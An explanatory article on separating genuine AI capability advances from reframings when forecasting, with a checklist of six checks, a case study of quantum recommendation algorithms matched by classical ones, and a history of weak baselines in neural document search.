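# Telling genuine capability advances from reframings when forecasting AI progress

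## What a claimed advance asserts, and how it can be a reframing

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating when AI systems will be able to do particular things, such as finishing a week's programming work without help or carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish. Forecasters mostly plot how well successive systems did on some test and extend the line. New methods complicate this, because research groups and companies regularly present a training technique, a network design or a new kind of hardware as a break with the past, and forecasters have to decide whether to revise their projections. Sometimes they should, but at other times a second group gives an older method the same data, tuning or computing power, and it performs as well as the new one.

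An announcement of a capability advance usually contains three claims. The level claim is that a system can now do something no system could do before. The attribution claim is that the new method caused the gain, rather than something else that changed. The trend claim is that progress will be faster from now on than past data imply. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one can be true while the other two are false.

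Suppose a laboratory adds a memory module to a language model and tests the model on 1,000 broken programs. It announces that the model repairs 360 of them, that the record a year ago was 300, that the module made the difference, and that progress will now speed up. But the laboratory also trained the model on three times as much code, and the model still repairs 360 programs with the module switched off. The record had been rising by about 60 programs a year and continues to rise at that rate. The level claim is therefore true, but the claims about the module and faster progress are false.

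In a different case, the module does raise the laboratory's model from 310 repairs to 360, with everything else unchanged, but a rival company's model had quietly reached 360 a month earlier, and the record keeps rising at its old pace. Only the attribution claim is then true. In another case, the module adds nothing and the rival was first, but the whole industry has just doubled its chip purchases, and the record rises by 120 a year from then on. The laboratory's forecast of faster progress comes true, but not because of its module.

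At least one safety policy already has separate conditions for how fast AI capabilities progress and why. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the automation of that research must be a plausible explanation for the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. If the rate doubled only because of more chips, the threshold would not apply.

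### Baselines, benchmarks and the common yardsticks

A baseline is the older or simpler method that researchers compare a new one against. The choice of baseline determines which claim the comparison can support. In the invented example, the attribution claim needs a comparison with the same model without its module, and the level claim needs a comparison with the previous record-holder. Announcements often report only one of these comparisons and leave readers to assume the result of the other.

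A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once the best systems score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers call this saturation, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that it tends to happen within one to three years.

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs. Training compute is used once, to build a model. Inference compute is used each time the model answers, and it grows when the model writes more text or makes more attempts. The distinction became important with reasoning models. Developers train these language models, by rewarding correct results, to write out long working before they answer. A comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one therefore changes both the training method and the inference compute per answer.

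Since single benchmarks saturate, forecasters who want to compare models over several years need something longer-lived. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. The statistics come from educational testing, where students sit different exams and the examiners still want to compare them. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* each model has a capability C, while each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's expected score is

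1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. In the methodology's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4) but very different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement can look moderate or dramatic depending on which benchmark the developer puts in the headline.

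The units of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it adds that other things people care about need not be linear in the same units. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis is more sceptical, arguing that modelling assumptions dictate the intervals, much as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This objection does little to weaken a level claim, which needs only the order of the models, but it matters much more for a trend claim, which depends on the spacing between them.

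The other common yardstick is the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that length was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

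The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time that an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks used to measure the horizon also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear success criteria that a program can check, so a horizon of eight hours does not imply that a model can do a day of anyone's job.

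The number is also imprecise. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but a horizon 10% or 20% above the previous best is still weak support for a level claim. Long horizons were especially hard to measure, and METR's suite was not reliable above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

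The two measures can be roughly converted into each other. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

### Where the gain in a reframing comes from

A reframing is a reported advance whose gain comes from changed inputs, a weak comparison, the scoring, extra resources or an ability that already existed. It need not involve dishonesty. Most reframings probably come about because researchers know their own method best and have every reason to make it work.

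Changed inputs are the easiest to overlook because they often appear in the description of the problem rather than the method. Unlike its rival, the new method may receive cleaner data, a faster way to read the data, or a hint about the form of the answer. Quantum computing has some clear cases from dequantization, which means finding a classical algorithm that, given comparable access to the data, nearly matches a quantum algorithm experts had thought was exponentially faster.

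The comparison can also be weak because a group compares its method with one that was already out of date, or runs a good older method on its default settings after spending months tuning its own. Part of the measured gap then comes from the poor choice or poor tuning of the older method.

Scoring can also produce a gain when the new system is hardly better. If a task has ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time passes about 11% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time passes about 60%. A steady improvement in the steps therefore appears as a jump in the score. Test questions that have leaked into the training data also raise the score without improving the model's ability.

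A gain credited to a new method can be real but come from extra resources. For example, the new model may have had more training compute, or a hundred attempts at each problem where the older model had one. Companies have been adding compute for years, so the past trend already includes the resulting gains. A forecaster who credits those gains to the new method and adds them to the trend counts them twice.

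Finally, the model may have had the ability all along. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools, repeated sampling or light training. When a new technique turns out to be better elicitation, an older model could have done the same thing with the right method.

These findings have different consequences for safety. If extra compute explains the gain, the attribution claim fails, but the system still has the new ability and any danger that comes with it. If the ability was already there, the level claim fails too. That can be worse news than the announcement, because models the public has used for months may have the same dangerous ability. Calling an advance a reframing is therefore a poor reason to worry less about it until someone has explained which claim failed and why.

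### One-off gains and trend breaks

Knowing that an advance is real doesn't tell a forecaster what will happen next. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases assembled to judge whether AI is likely to advance in jumps, measures the size of a jump in years of past progress. If a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, a new development might bring it to 800 today. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken 100 years, and they took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of 100 years or more large.

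That arithmetic covers the jump but not the growth that follows. If growth returns to 2 units a year, the development was a one-off gain, and the quantity will be 820 after ten years. If growth rises to 20 units a year and stays there, there has been a trend break, and the quantity will be 1,000 after the same period. A trend break can also happen without a jump, when growth speeds up. There may then be no announcement to examine, and forecasters will need several new data points to see the change.

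If some danger begins at 900 units, the world has fifty years to prepare for it after a one-off gain and five years after a trend break.

### What the two errors cost, and the order of the checks

A forecaster who mistakes a reframing for a real advance predicts progress too early. Governments and companies then spend money and attention on precautions against systems that don't arrive when predicted, and they have some reason to ignore the next warning. A forecaster who dismisses a real advance predicts progress too late, and the new ability arrives before the safeguards, tests or laws that would have taken months or years to prepare. There is no general reason to expect the two errors to be equally harmful. The harm depends on the ability, since a late warning about the design of pathogens might do damage that a premature warning about chess programs would not. The discount, which is the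 amount by which a forecaster shrinks a reported gain before using it in the forecast, is therefore separate from the decision about precautions.

The checks below are in this order because each one corrects the comparison that the later ones rely on. Tuning an older method is a waste of effort if it still lacks data that the new one received, and a trend line fitted to uncorrected scores will include all their errors. The earlier checks also tend to take less work. A careful reader can often tell from the paper alone whether the methods had the same inputs, but tuning them equally usually requires rerunning the experiments.

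| Check | Question | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Did the older method have the same data and the same access to it? | Attribution |
| 2. Rival | Is the baseline the strongest older method? | Level and attribution |
| 3. Equal effort | Did both methods get equal tuning, data and compute? | Attribution |
| 4. Measure | Does the jump survive other scoring rules and fresh questions? | Level |
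| 5. Compute and earlier ability | How much of the gain is left after allowing for extra compute and for what older models could already do? | Attribution and level |
| 6. Trend | Has the rate of progress changed, or only the level? | Trend |

A failed check counts only against the claim in that row. If an older method catches up at the third check, the attribution claim fails, but the new system may still hold the record, so the forecaster still tests the level claim at the fourth. The trend claim needs its own test even if every earlier claim has failed, because progress can speed up for reasons not mentioned in any announcement.

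## Checking what the new method is given: quantum algorithms matched by classical ones

In 2016 two computer scientists published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any ordinary, or classical, algorithm then known. Two years later an undergraduate gave a classical algorithm the same data in the same form, and the exponential gap disappeared. Both algorithms have mathematical proofs, so we can say quite exactly how much of the gain came from the method and how much from its input.

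### The quantum algorithm

An online shop can record its customers' tastes in a matrix with one row for each of its m users and one column for each of its n products. Most of the entries are missing. Recommendation systems fill them in by assuming that the matrix is close to one of low rank k, in which every row is a mixture of the same k basic patterns. This is plausible because shoppers tend to fall into a limited number of types. *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (Preskill, 2018) suggests 100 million users, a million products and a rank of about 100 as realistic figures.

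A classical system usually works out the k patterns in advance, in time polynomial in m and n. When a user arrives, it compares that user's row with the patterns and picks a product with a high predicted value. This takes about nk steps, or 100 million with Preskill's figures. Kerenidis and Prakash (2016) observed in *Quantum Recommendation Systems* that the shop needs only one good product, not the whole predicted row. An algorithm can therefore return a product at random, as long as the products the user would like most are the most likely to be chosen.

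Quantum computers produce samples of this kind naturally. The state of 20 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, has about a million amplitudes, so it can hold a row of a million ratings. Measuring the qubits returns a single position rather than the amplitudes themselves, with probability proportional to the square of the amplitude at that position. Kerenidis and Prakash's algorithm loads a user's row into a quantum state, removes everything except the strongest patterns and then measures. Its running time is polynomial in k but only polylogarithmic in mn, meaning it grows as a power of the logarithm of mn. With Preskill's figures, n is a million, while the base-2 logarithm of mn is about 47.

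This speedup was more credible than earlier ones. Many quantum algorithms for machine learning assumed that someone would supply the data as quantum states, or they returned a quantum state to a user who wanted a list of numbers. Kerenidis and Prakash described a data structure for preparing their states, and their algorithm returned a sample, which was what the shop needed. But the only evidence for an exponential advantage was that no one had found a fast classical method, and Preskill pointed out that no convincing theoretical argument ruled one out.

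### The data structure works for both computers

Kerenidis and Prakash's data structure stores each row in a binary tree. For the row (3, 4), the leaves hold the squares 9 and 16, along with the signs of the entries, and the root holds the sum of the squares, 25. A quantum computer can use these values to prepare a state with amplitudes 3/5 and 4/5. For longer rows, each node above the leaves holds the sum of the two nodes below it.

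A classical computer can also use these stored numbers. It starts at the root of the tree and walks down, choosing each branch with probability proportional to the number stored there. It reaches position 1 with probability 9/25 and position 2 with probability 16/25, just as if it had measured the quantum state. For a row of a million entries, this takes about 20 steps.

For two years, no one seems to have seen why this mattered. In *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls giving his student Ewin Tang the project of proving that no classical algorithm could match the quantum one. He thought this was obviously true, because the quantum algorithm relied on phase estimation, a routine also central to the quantum algorithm for factoring. Tang tried for a year to rule out a fast classical algorithm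 and then found one. Going by the dates in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), the exponential advantage lasted from 29 March 2016 to 10 July 2018.

*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) gives the classical computer what researchers now call sample-and-query access. For a list of numbers x, the computer can look up any entry, get the length ‖x‖ (the square root of the sum of the squares), and draw a position i with probability x_i²/‖x‖². This last operation, called length-squared sampling, is powerful because it finds large entries without a search. If one entry in a million is enormous, finding it by looking up entries at random would take hundreds of thousands of tries, but length-squared sampling finds it almost immediately.

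Length-squared sampling also gives a quick estimate of an inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists. Take x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2), whose inner product is 3·1 + 4·2 = 11. The computer draws i with probability x_i²/25 and outputs 25·y_i/x_i:

- With probability 9/25 it draws position 1 and outputs 25·1/3 ≈ 8.33.
- With probability 16/25 it draws position 2 and outputs 25·2/4 = 12.5.

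The mean output is (9/25)·(25/3) + (16/25)·12.5 = 3 + 8 = 11, the correct answer. The standard deviation of one output is 2, so the average of 100 draws will typically be off by about 0.2. In general, the standard deviation is at most ‖x‖‖y‖ however long the lists are, so reaching a given error relative to ‖x‖‖y‖ takes no more draws for lists of a million entries than for lists of two.

### Tang's algorithm step by step

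The whole algorithm has four stages:

1. It draws a set of rows from the matrix, favouring long rows, and then a set of columns, favouring large entries in those rows. It rescales what it has drawn to correct for the favouritism. The result is a small square matrix, or sketch, whose size depends on the rank and the desired accuracy but not on m or n.
2. It computes the strongest patterns in the sketch, using a method that Frieze, Kannan and Vempala had devised long before. These patterns define a low-rank approximation of the full matrix, which the algorithm never writes out. It keeps only a recipe for building the approximation from the sampled rows.
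3. It estimates the inner product of the user's row with each sampled row, and multiplies the resulting short list by a small matrix from stage 2. This gives a set of weights. The user's predicted row is the sum of the sampled rows, each multiplied by its weight.
4. It draws a product from that weighted sum by rejection sampling, again without writing out the row.

Rejection sampling draws proposed answers from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards some of them, so that the rest follow the desired distribution. Suppose the predicted row is (3, 4) + (1, 2) = (4, 6). The algorithm should return position 1 with probability 16/52 and position 2 with probability 36/52. It first chooses one of the two rows in proportion to their squared lengths, 25 and 5, and then draws a position from the chosen row. It therefore proposes position 1 a third of the time and position 2 two-thirds of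 the time. It accepts position 1 with probability 4²/(2·(3² + 1²)) = 0.8 and position 2 with probability 6²/(2·(4² + 2²)) = 0.9, and otherwise starts again. The accepted answers come out in the ratio 16 to 36, as required. Each decision uses only the entries at the proposed position. The procedure slows down when the rows nearly cancel each other out, because it then rejects most proposals.

### Fast in theory, slow in practice

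Like the quantum algorithm, Tang's has a running time that is polynomial in the rank and polylogarithmic in the size of the matrix. The polynomial, however, was enormous. Aaronson's announcement mentions exponents of 33 and 24. In the revised paper the time grows as

‖A‖_F²⁴ / (σ²⁴ ε¹² η⁶)

where ‖A‖_F is the overall size of the matrix (the square root of the sum of all its squared entries), σ is the strength below which the algorithm ignores a pattern, and ε and η are error tolerances. Since σ is roughly ‖A‖_F/√k, the first factor amounts to k¹². With a rank of 100 and ε of 0.1, k¹²/ε¹² is 10³⁶. The ordinary method needs about 10⁸ steps per recommendation, so no shop had a reason to switch.

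Such formulas give worst-case guarantees, and the actual running time can be much shorter. Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice*, tested this by implementing Tang's algorithm and a related one for systems of linear equations. They first built artificial equations with 2⁵⁰ unknowns, about a quadrillion, and varied the rank together with the condition number, which is the ratio between the strongest and weakest patterns. At a rank and condition number of 10, the theoretical bound implied some 10²² operations, but the program finished in 29 hours on 20 processors. Its answers were useless, however, with an average relative error of more than 400%. Even at a rank and condition number of 3, the error was about 41%.

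On smaller random matrices, with 40,000 rows and 20,000 columns, Arrazola and colleagues could sample far more of the matrix, and the typical error at rank 5 fell to 8.7%. The error rose in proportion to both the rank and the condition number. At these sizes Tang's innovations didn't help with speed either. Computing the answer directly from the sketch was faster than estimating it by sampling, and standard library functions drew samples orders of magnitude faster than the tree did. The algorithms worked well only on very large matrices of low rank and low condition number, whereas real datasets are often sparse (mostly zeros) and of high rank.

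Theorists have since lowered the exponents considerably. *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (Chia, Gilyén and colleagues, 2019) reduced the dependence on ε from the twelfth power to the sixth. The power of k in this version lies between 3 and 8, depending on how evenly the strength is spread over the patterns. This reduces the 10³⁶ in the earlier example to between 10¹² and 10²². *An Improved Classical Singular Value Transformation for Quantum Machine Learning* (Bakshi and Tang, 2023) lowered the exponents further, but *Fast and Practical Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Solving Linear Systems* (2023) still described those of existing methods as too large for practical use.

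*The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how closely classical algorithms can match quantum ones. It counts how many times an algorithm must query its input matrix A, in terms of ρ, which is the Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F divided by the largest singular value. For linear equations at a fixed condition number and accuracy, quantum algorithms need about ρ queries, and the best classical ones had improved from ρ⁶ to ρ⁴. The paper proves that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no classical algorithm can do better than ρ⁴ in the worst case. At ρ = 100, that is roughly a hundred quantum queries against a hundred million classical ones. The hard cases are matrices with about ρ² rows and columns, for which a classical algorithm can hardly do better than read every entry.

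A large quantum advantage therefore remains, though it is polynomial instead of exponential, and it may still be useful. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite an estimate that fourth-power speedups are considerably more promising than quadratic ones on early error-corrected quantum computers. Their own result covers matrices designed to be hard, and it leaves out the computation needed to build the data structure for both the quantum and classical algorithms.

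### The attribution claim fell and the level rose

Kerenidis and Prakash's level claim was that a computer could make a recommendation in polylogarithmic time. Tang's classical algorithm strengthened this claim because it runs on existing computers, while the quantum algorithm needs a large, reliable quantum computer with quantum access to its memory. The attribution claim, that quantum computing accounted for the exponential gain, turned out to be false. The gain came from the tree, which made the data more convenient to use, and from asking for a sample, which is easier to produce than a full row. Earlier classical algorithms had neither advantage.

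Aaronson called the result "both a defeat and a victory for quantum algorithms research", because Tang would not have found the classical algorithm without the quantum one to imitate. The victory was mostly theoretical, both because of the large exponents and because Tang's guarantees assume that the shop already knows a constant fraction of all its users' preferences. Tang describes this assumption as impractical, and standard methods can manage with a far smaller fraction. A forecaster in 2018 therefore had good reason to lower expectations for quantum machine learning, but little reason to think recommendations would improve.

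The episode also shows that the claim "exponentially faster than the best known algorithm" depends on how well researchers have studied the older method, and they may have given it little attention under the new conditions. A proof that no classical algorithm can do better, such as the one by Chakrabarti and colleagues, is much stronger evidence. AI researchers almost never have such proofs, so their best substitute is to try seriously to make the older method work with the new input.

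### Which other speedups disappeared

Principal component analysis, a standard statistical tool, finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. *Quantum principal component analysis* (Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost, 2013) described a quantum version that was exponentially faster than existing algorithms. Within months of the recommendation result, Tang produced a classical counterpart in *Quantum principal component analysis only achieves an exponential speedup* (2018) and traced the quantum speedup to the assumption that the quantum states were already prepared.

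Chia and colleagues then explained why the trick kept working. Given sample-and-query access to two matrices, a classical computer can obtain slightly looser access of the same kind to an approximation of their product, in time that does not depend on their size. The same holds for sums and for a wide class of functions of a matrix, so a long calculation can chain these steps without writing out a large matrix. This single framework covered recommendations, principal component analysis, clustering, support vector machines (a method of classification), low-rank regression and several other tasks. For principal component analysis, it also cut one exponent in the running time from 36 to 6.

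The framework depends on low rank, or at least on a matrix in which a few patterns dominate. It does not apply to the quantum algorithm that Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd introduced for sparse systems of equations, which can have high rank. A fast classical algorithm for that problem would let classical computers simulate every quantum computation efficiently, which few experts believe is possible. But according to Chia and colleagues, the quantum algorithm's speedup is exponential only if the condition number stays very small as the system grows, and in typical datasets it doesn't.

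### When the older method gets too much

Tang argued that researchers should always compare quantum algorithms that take ready-made states with classical algorithms that have sampling access. Cotler, Huang and McClean (2021), in *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks*, objected that this comparison can unfairly favour the classical algorithm. In their simplest example, an algorithm receives several lists of 2ⁿ numbers. All the entries are equal, except that the first entry of one list has a minus sign, and the task is to find that list. A classical algorithm with sample-and-query access only has to look at the first entry of each list. A quantum algorithm that receives the lists as quantum states has to distinguish almost identical states, which takes time proportional to 2ⁿ. For lists of a billion entries, it needs on the order of a billion copies of the states.

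Since a quantum computer can do anything a classical computer can, it should never do worse by such a margin in a fair comparison. Cotler and colleagues conclude that sample-and-query access can provide far more information than the quantum state does. They also give an example in which the lists are very different from one another and the quantum computer still needs exponential time. They propose allowing the classical algorithm only what a quantum computer could efficiently extract from its own input, such as measurement results. Under that rule, quantum principal component analysis regains an exponential advantage, which Huang and colleagues had established in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2021).

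The objection applies when the data are themselves quantum, for example when they come from a physics experiment. Cotler and colleagues say it does not apply when the quantum states encode numbers from a classical memory. Preparing the states then takes at least as much work as setting up sample-and-query access, so the comparison is reasonable and the quantum algorithms that have been dequantized offer no exponential speedup. Product ratings are classical data stored in classical memory, so Tang's conclusion about the recommendation algorithm stands.

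### An advantage that begins with the same data

Huang and McClean later took part in a project that avoids the dispute by giving the quantum and classical computers the same input. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, a collaboration that included Caltech and Google Quantum AI, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) consider a stream of random samples from a large classical dataset. Each computer sees one sample at a time and updates its memory. They proved that for certain tasks, including classification and solving linear equations, a quantum computer needs memory that grows only polylogarithmically with the problem size N. A classical computer cannot do these tasks if its memory grows as any fixed power of N below 1, such as N^0.99.

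In the quantum method, called quantum oracle sketching, the computer uses each sample to make a small adjustment to its quantum state and then discards the sample. After enough samples, the adjustments add up to a good approximation of the whole dataset, in a form that a quantum algorithm can consult. For a fixed accuracy, an algorithm that consults the data Q times needs about NQ² samples. A classical computer has to keep information from earlier samples in its memory, which has size S. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of samples multiplied by S must be at least about N·Q_C, where Q_C is the number of consultations a classical algorithm needs. If both computers see NQ² samples, the classical memory must therefore be at least about Q_C/Q². The quantum computer saves memory whenever its advantage in consultations is better than quadratic, and for some problems Q is constant while Q_C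 is nearly as large as N.

This proof doesn't depend on which classical algorithms are known, so a discovery like Tang's can't overturn it. It applies to classical methods that have to work on every dataset of the given type, including ones constructed to be hard. The evidence is weaker for real data. Zhao and colleagues simulated classifying movie reviews and analyzing gene activity in single cells, and estimated that fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits could replace a classical memory four to six orders of magnitude larger. They compared the quantum method with general-purpose classical algorithms and left methods tailored to the datasets for later work.

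The memory advantage is also easy to mistake for a speed advantage. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with memory proportional to N has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice. That much memory is easy to provide in their simulations, since 60 million stored numbers (a million times 60) take up less than a gigabyte.

No one has yet demonstrated the advantage on a quantum computer. In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) points out that the quantum state must survive until the entire data stream has passed through, and that the machine must accept new data during a computation. He tested a version that prepares the circuits beforehand on a classical computer, using it to match DNA sequences. It needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were too deep for current devices, and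 preparing them in advance loses the guaranteed memory saving. Here the attribution claim is supported by a proof but the level claim has not been demonstrated on a machine, the reverse of what happened with recommendations.

### The access question for AI systems

An AI system also receives more than the question. Suppose a new model answers 70% of a set of research questions with a search engine, and its predecessor answered 50% without one. If the predecessor reaches 68% with the search engine, the new model accounts for 2 points of the gain and the search engine for 18. But if the predecessor stays at 50% because it searches badly, skill at searching is part of the new model's advance, which then accounts for all 20 points.

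A forecaster can go through five kinds of access.

| Access | What to find out | A fair rerun of the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Could the model run code, or use a calculator or proof checker? How often? | Same tools, same limits |
| Retrieval | Could it search the web or a set of documents? Up to what date? | Same documents, same cut-off date |
| Hints | Did the prompts include a plan, a worked example or corrections? | Same prompts, including the follow-ups |
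| Human selection | Who chose the problems and picked out the good answers? From how many attempts? | Same problems, number of attempts and rule for choosing |
| Answers in the training data | Was the question or its solution public before training ended? | New questions, written after both models' training |

Unequal tools, retrieval or hints mainly weaken the attribution claim, since the system as a whole can still do what its developers say. Human selection can also weaken the level claim. If an expert had to pick one correct proof out of 500 attempts, the model and the expert have the ability together, but the model may not have it alone. An answer in the training data is the most serious problem, because the model may only be recalling it. People have already mistaken published answers for new AI proofs.

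A rerun can also be too generous to the older model, which parallels Cotler and colleagues' objection. If the new model was given only a question and the older one is given a document that outlines the solution, a tie is weak evidence that the two are equally capable. Their rule carries over fairly directly, so the older model should get only what the new one had or could have worked out from it.

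Chakrabarti and colleagues' paper on the fourth-power gap is a good case for the checklist because OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol discovered its central result. In their disclosure of AI use, the researchers write that they posed the opening question and the follow-ups, and suggested isolating the general framework behind the proofs. They then worked with GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to extend the result and rewrite proofs that even experts had found hard to follow, and they checked all the results themselves.

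Simple recall is an unlikely explanation, because earlier lower bounds for such problems were at most quadratic in ρ and other researchers had listed the improvement as an open problem. This supports the level claim that an AI model can find a new theorem of this kind when specialists give it a well-chosen question. The disclosure is less informative about how reliably models can do this, because it omits the tools they used and the number of failed attempts. It also doesn't settle whether GPT-6.1 Sol was better at this than earlier models. Testing that would require giving an earlier model the same opening question, the same follow-ups and as many attempts.

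## Choosing the strongest older method as the rival

A comparison with equal inputs is still unfair if the older method was a poor choice. For a level claim, the right rival is the best method for the same problem from any field, however old or simple. Researchers often pick something weaker, usually a recent method of the same kind as their own. When others later tried a stronger rival, most of the gains they examined shrank or disappeared. But in document search, which had a long record of such disappointments, a later neural method beat the strong rivals, and a prominent critic withdrew his complaint within about a year.

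### How to find the rival

The search should start from the problem rather than the method, because the best older method may come from people who call the problem something else. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) point out in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* that information filtering was called "selective dissemination of information" in the 1960s. Someone who searches only for the modern term could wrongly conclude that there is no earlier work.

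A paper that claims an advance sometimes includes a comparison with the stronger rival. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed neural methods for solving the equations of fluid flow. Three of the papers it covered reported a comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a comparison with a stronger one in the results section or appendix.

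Trivial methods belong on the list too. Examples include predicting the average of past cases, predicting no change, recommending the most popular product to everyone, and using a greedy rule, which takes whatever looks best at each step. These methods take almost no effort to try, and several published neural methods have performed worse than them.

Claims about speed need an extra condition, because most numerical methods can run faster if they are allowed to be less accurate. McGreivy and Hakim therefore require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time. Without that rule, they note, a method could be rated orders of magnitude faster than itself, simply by running it at lower accuracy. Suppose an older program takes 100 seconds and is off by 0.1%, while a neural network takes one second and is off by 5%. The network is a hundred times faster in that comparison, but the older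 program may reach a 5% error in half a second on a coarser grid, which makes it the faster of the two at equal accuracy.

The best test of whether a new component caused an improvement is often to add it to a system that is already strong. Beating a weak system is less informative, because the component may only supply something the strong system already has.

### Ten years of improvements in document search that didn't add up

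Document search has unusually good records for this kind of checking. Since the 1990s the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US evaluation programme, has published test collections. Each has a fixed set of documents, a list of queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant. Researchers can compare a new system with any earlier one that was tested on the same collection.

A common score is average precision. For each relevant document in the ranked list, the scorer calculates what share of the documents up to and including that one are relevant, then averages these shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. The system's overall score is the mean of its average precision over all queries.

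In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected results on several TREC collections from papers at two leading conferences, covering 1998 to 2008 at one and 2004 to 2008 at the other. Many of the papers claimed significant improvements, but their companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, reported no overall gain in absolute effectiveness during the period.

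This can happen without any false results. If ten groups each add one idea to a plain search engine and each gains 5%, the ideas may be ten separate improvements or much the same improvement found ten times. The only way to tell is to add the ideas to a strong system, which few groups did.

Jimmy Lin, a search researcher at the University of Waterloo, complained nine years later that little had changed. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), he took two recent papers on neural search and ran a well-tuned older method on the same collection, Robust04, which has about 528,000 documents and 250 queries. The older method had two parts:

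- BM25 is a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more, repeated words add less each time, and long documents get no advantage from their length.
- RM3 is a form of query expansion. It runs the search once, picks out characteristic words from the top results, adds them to the query and searches again.

The best neural model in one paper had an average precision of 0.2971, and Lin's old-fashioned search reached 0.2973. In the other paper, the best neural model scored 0.272, against more than 0.295 for Lin's search. That paper had compared its model with BM25 without query expansion, in a version that scored only 0.238. Lin's version of BM25 alone reached about 0.253. He suspected the main reason was how much effort each side had put into tuning, which is the next check in the list. But he also noted that half a dozen different formulas go by the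 name BM25, so a fair comparison needs both the right rival and a good implementation of it.

Lin acknowledged that his two papers were only examples. Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, then searched eleven major conferences and journals from 2005 to 2018 for every paper with results on Robust04 (*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, 2019). They found 109 with usable scores, and these showed no upward trend. A third of the papers used a baseline worse than the median system at the original 2004 competition. Only six reported a score above the best system of 2004, and the highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009 and came from combining several rankings.

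Yang and colleagues also tested whether neural models could improve a strong system. They used five models from a popular software toolkit to re-rank the results of Lin's tuned search, which scored 0.3033 in one version of the experiment. One, DRMM, raised this to 0.3152, a statistically significant gain. The other four changed the score by less than 0.004 in either direction. The test therefore supported the claim that DRMM itself improves search results, although its score was far below the 2009 record. The other models' failures may be due as much to the training data as to neural networks, since the models had relevance judgments for only a few hundred queries to learn from.

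Leaderboards were little help in finding the true record. Yang, Zhang and Lin (2019), in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*, noted that the website Papers With Code then listed Lin's tuned baseline, at about 0.30, as the state of the art on Robust04. A higher score, 0.3686, had been published ten years earlier.

### How Lin changed his mind

In October 2018, about two months before Lin's complaint appeared, Google released BERT, a transformer language model. Transformers are neural networks that relate every word in a text to the others. Google had pretrained BERT on a large amount of general text, so other researchers could adapt it to their own tasks with much less data than they would need to train a model from scratch.

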